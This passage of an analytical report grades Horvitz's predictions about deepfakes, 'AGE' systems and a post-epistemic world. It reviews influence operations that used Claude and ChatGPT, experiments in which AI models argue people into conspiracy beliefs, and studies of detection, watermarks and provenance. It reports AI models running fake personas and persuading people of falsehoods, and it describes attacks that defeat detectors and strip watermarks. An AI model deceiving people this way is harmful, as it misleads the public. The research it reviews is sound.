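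The closest documented design to an AGE system comes from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described leaked GoLaxy documents. The documents outline a system that gathers social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses a language model to write posts for particular people, adjusting them as the targets respond. They also mention files on 117 members of the US Congress. The design includes Horvitz's audience model and feedback loop, but not a search over false histories or a plan for staged events. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or psychological profiles, and the documents may only describe what it hoped to sell.

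AI companies have better evidence of how people use their models, though each company sees only the use of its own. In *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic described a commercial influence service that ran more than 100 fake personas. The operators used Claude to write content and to make tactical decisions about when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The service's clients supplied the political narratives, and none of the content went viral. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

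### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

An AGE system would work only if AI could persuade people of false explanations. The first large experiment on the subject found instead that AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

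Costello and others then tested the reverse. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised and lowered belief by about the same amount, somewhat more than ten points on a 100-point scale. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, as the standard version had much the same effect. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Persuasion of this kind seems to depend heavily on being free to make things up, which an AGE system would be designed to do.

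Modeling the audience may matter less than Horvitz expected. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, while training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51% and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

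In all three experiments, people agreed to talk with a model that could answer each doubt, but a compositional deepfake has to work on people who merely scroll past it. None of the experiments tested Horvitz's assumption that a planned series of fake videos and staged events persuades people more than a single fake does, and his argument for the danger of synthetic histories depends on it.

### Grades for claims 4 and 5

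Claim 4, on compositional deepfakes, has come true. PRISONBREAK combined several AI-made videos with real events to tell one false story, and the timing and polish of the material suggest planning. This grade is more generous than Horvitz's own view in January 2026, perhaps because he expects to see more of the plan. Nobody has documented the most elaborate version, with stored fakes, tests on small groups and a staged event that holds the story together.

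That grade covers only execution. PRISONBREAK fooled news outlets but did not bring a crowd to the prison. Storm-1516 has drawn millions of views, and members of the US Congress have repeated some of its stories, including one that Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. These views and repetitions don't measure how many people changed their minds.

The AGE systems described in claim 5 have not yet been seen. Software can now draft false narratives, estimate how survey respondents will react and manage fake accounts, but no published case shows a system combining these abilities to choose a false history and plan the fakes for it. Cost may be part of the reason. Storm-1516 can place an article for a few hundred euros and has paid an influencer $100 for a post, so its operators have little need for software to plan their fakes.

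## Whether people can still tell fact from fiction

Horvitz's post-epistemic world would arrive only if fakes became hard to recognise and countermeasures failed. Fakes would also have to deceive so many people, or make so many stop believing genuine evidence, that a society could no longer agree on basic facts. Researchers have measured how well people recognise fakes far better than they have measured these wider effects.

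### The argument from adversarial networks

Horvitz based claim 6, that neither people nor software would reliably recognise deepfakes, on the way a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns. A generator turns random noise *z* into an image *G*(*z*), and a detector *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the detector to raise, and the generator to lower, the quantity

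E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))],

where *x* is a real image and E denotes an average. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2014, showed that in the ideal case the fakes become statistically identical to real images and the detector can only answer ½ every time. Horvitz placed this process "at the foundation of deepfakes".

His conclusion doesn't quite follow, because real generators fall short of the ideal and the detector used in training is only one of many possible detectors. In 2020 Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector on images from one GAN and found that it could also spot images from many other GANs.

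Most newer generators don't train against a detector. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been mixed into real images. Flow matching, a simpler variant behind many recent open models, learns a velocity *v* for each noisy image *x*ₜ at time *t*. Solving d*x*ₜ/d*t* = *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) from random noise produces a picture that fits the prompt *c*. The training objective measures prediction accuracy and doesn't test whether the picture would fool anyone.

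A weaker version of the argument still applies. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, no detector can exceed an accuracy of (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of image. This distance is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Any training method that makes fakes more like real images lowers this limit. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) add in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* that a generator may reproduce a real photograph exactly, and then nothing in the picture can reveal its origin. Attackers can also use a detector after training, by adjusting a finished fake until it passes. When Hashmi's group did this with changes too small to see, the accuracy of all twenty detectors they tested fell below 2%.

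### How well people do

In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found that people's average accuracy in detecting deepfakes was 55.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The largest recent tests were online games. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Microsoft quiz from August 2024, and Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* describes a similar test at Northwestern University. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used English recordings. Two smaller studies used video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed students silent five-second clips, and the table gives its results for clips of people speaking in public. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) used historical, film and nature scenes.

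| Study | Material | Participants | Fakes identified | Real items identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | Images | 12,500 | 63% | about 60% |
| Kellogg Insight | Images | over 50,000 | 76% | 74% |
| Müller and Choong | Speech | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video of speakers | about 118 | 53% | 76% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video of scenes | 87 | about 57% | 64% |

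About two-thirds of the images in the Microsoft test were AI-made, so a player who called every image fake would have scored about 67%, higher than the actual average of 62%. The Northwestern players did best. Matt Groh, who worked on that test, thinks people may be much better at finding fakes when they study an image than when they scroll past it.

The students in Shykula's study could not tell some of the newest fakes from real footage. They called 24% of the genuine clips fake, and only 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had animated from a real first frame. All of these tests asked people to judge a file in isolation, but outside the laboratory they can also ask who posted it and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

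### How well software does

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious online in 2024. It included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio figure may be too high, because for some recordings the researchers used the label "fake" only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The best image detector was right 99% of the time when it called an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

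Free detectors did much worse. Their AUC ranged from 0.43 to 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, although most had scored above 0.9 on older academic tests. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that better tuning raised one open-source method to 81% accuracy on the same benchmark. Chandra's group estimated that trained analysts, who also search for the original source, are right at least 90% of the time.

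Newer generators have made detection harder. Hashmi and colleagues found that the best available detector's accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators released in 2022 to 76% on those from 2026. A detector with high accuracy can also miss most fakes when false alarms have to be rare. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), no detector caught more than 13.5% of modern AI images at a false alarm rate of 5% on real ones.

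Much of this failure comes from old training data. Many detectors were trained on GAN images and other early fakes, which *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) gives as one reason they do poorly on real political deepfakes. Shykula's group retrained a detector on clips from one recent generator, and its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators absent from its training data. Retraining on clips from two other generators gave little or no overall benefit. Detectors can therefore catch up with new generators, but they need continual retraining on suitable material.

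### Fakes in the 2024 elections

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, found no documented case of a deepfake video changing the result of a 2024 election. The closest case is an audio recording from Slovakia in September 2023, in which the opposition politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found cheap fakes, which are made without AI, about seven times as often as AI-made content in its collection of false claims about the 2024 US election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political uses of AI from around the world and judged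 that half were not meant to deceive. Such counts include only fakes that someone noticed, so they may miss the most convincing ones.

Raza argues that the serious harm came through fraud and sexual imagery instead. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. These harms are grave, but they differ from the loss of shared facts that Horvitz feared.

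### Doubt about genuine evidence

A person can also benefit from deepfakes without making one, by calling real footage fake. In September 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window as probably AI-generated, although his press team had already indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might "have to just blame AI".

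Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this liar's dividend in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but the claim helped them little when people had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, so false denials may now work better against video evidence.

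The evidence that people have become more suspicious is limited. Müller and Choong compared their 2026 listeners with those in a similar 2021 game. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, which they interpret as growing scepticism. But the recordings changed between the two games, and people playing a game about fakes expect to hear them. In Shykula's study, people were more inclined to accept videos than to doubt them.

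Telling people that a video is fake doesn't always stop it from influencing how they judge the person in it. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, even if they had read a warning and believed it.

Recent conflicts have led people both to believe fake footage and to doubt real footage. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, several Indian outlets reported as real a deepfake in which a Pakistani army spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two jets. The next month, according to Hashmi and colleagues, the three most viral AI-made clips of missile strikes in the Middle East drew more than 100 million views. X's chatbot, Grok, gave contradictory answers about whether the same video was real.

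In March 2026, during the war with Iran, social media users claimed that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that a genuine video of him was AI-made, pointing to a supposed sixth finger. He responded with another video, filmed in a café, which some of them also called fake. This is almost the reverse of the second half of claim 3, in which Horvitz imagined someone using a deepfake to pass off a dead leader as alive. Indonesian politicians circulated a deepfake of the former president Suharto before the 2024 election, but he had died in 2008 and they did not pretend he was still alive.

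### What surveys of trust can show

Trust in news has been fairly steady internationally. The Reuters Institute's annual survey found that 44% of people trusted most news most of the time in 2021, 42% in 2022, and 40% in each year from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, 58% were worried about telling true from false online. In the United States, Gallup found that trust in the mass media fell from 34% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. Only 8% of Republicans trusted the mass media in 2025, compared with 51% of Democrats, which suggests that politics matters at least as much as AI.

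These surveys measure attitudes, and people can distrust news while still judging it well. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay (2025) pooled experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries and found that people generally rated true news as more accurate than false news. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. Most of the experiments used headlines, so they are limited evidence about deepfakes, but the results don't fit the claim that people can no longer tell fact from fiction.

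### Whether the technology matters

These results would not surprise Uscinski. He told The Atlantic that most people who accept human-caused climate change have not studied the data but are listening to sources they trust, and that people who deny it are also listening to sources they trust. If so, better fakes should change few minds. Marwick made a similar point about a fake Joe Biden confessing to a crime.

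Horvitz pointed to the speed of testing and revision, the quality of the fakes, and the ease of making them and placing several on a timeline. PRISONBREAK's video of the Evin strike shows how fast a fake can now appear, but no known campaign has improved its fakes through systematic testing.

The evidence on the quality of fakes favours Uscinski and Marwick. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that a deepfake of a political scandal deceived people no more often than the same false story in text or audio. Storm-1516 reached millions with hired actors, and cheap fakes predominated in the 2024 elections. Uscinski's position is weaker on persuasion, because conversations with AI have both strengthened and weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. So far, better technology has changed the supply of false evidence more clearly than the public's willingness to accept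 it.

### Signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

Signed provenance starts with a hash, a short code computed from the file. The camera, editing program or AI service puts the hash in a record of the file's origin and edits, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone has changed the file without updating the record, the hashes won't match. A valid signature shows who signed the record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

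An invisible watermark is a slight change to the picture or sound that software can read later, often as a number pointing to a stored copy of the signed record. It can survive when a website deletes the record attached to the file. A fingerprint is a rough code that software computes from the file without changing it. The code stays similar after small edits, so software can look for a match in a database, although unrelated files sometimes match.

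Young and colleagues worked through 60 possible combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin, and all of them depended on either a valid signed record attached to the file or a watermark leading to a stored record whose hash matched. Most files today have no such record, so this doesn't mean that a third of files can be verified.

The same methods can discredit genuine evidence. Young's group describes an attacker who makes a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI tool. The tool accurately records that it edited the image, and a careless website labels the whole photograph AI-generated. Showing which part changed would expose the trick. In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from a fake and signs it with a stolen certificate so that it appears to come from a camera.

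Checking whether unsigned pictures are authentic may become less useful as image generators improve. Hashmi and colleagues developed a method that certifies an image as authentic only if no known generator can closely reproduce it. A 2022 generator failed to reproduce 1,116 of 3,000 images from Reddit, but generators from 2024 failed on at most 79. This strengthens Horvitz's case for signing genuine pictures when they are taken, though few people can yet do so.

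### Labels in practice and in law

Platforms often lose or hide these signals. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a signed record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts.

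*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images posted on X that an OpenAI model had made. None still had a signed record, because X removes such data from uploads. OpenAI's checker found a watermark in only 36, partly because the company was still introducing the watermark. The checker flagged none of the 200 real images it was also tested on.

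Governments have begun to require labels. China's rules on synthetic media took effect in 2023, and South Korea's AI Basic Act followed in January 2026. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. California has given large platforms until January 2027 to detect and display provenance data, and camera makers until 2028 to offer it. Its law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, but Young and colleagues say that skilled attackers can remove even the best ones. People who run open-source generators themselves can leave their fakes unmarked.

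Horvitz's condition, an "absence of mitigations", never fully held. The technical defences were patchy, but he had also recommended good journalism and media literacy. According to Raza, the election deepfakes of 2024 were exposed mostly by journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users. These older defences seem to have done more than provenance to prevent the worst outcome so far.

### Grades for claims 3, 6 and 7

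The second half of claim 3, that someone would pass off a dead leader as alive, has not yet been seen.

Claim 6, that detection would fail, has come true. By the end of 2025, people judging files by eye or ear did little better than chance on average, and the best commercial detectors were wrong about more than a fifth of the suspicious videos in Chandra's test. However, Horvitz's explanation for the failure fits GANs better than the generators that replaced them. Analysts who trace a file to its source can still do much better.

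The post-epistemic world described in claim 7 has not yet appeared. There is no good evidence that people had broadly lost the ability to tell fact from fiction by the end of 2025. The warning was about the next generation or two, so this doesn't refute it.
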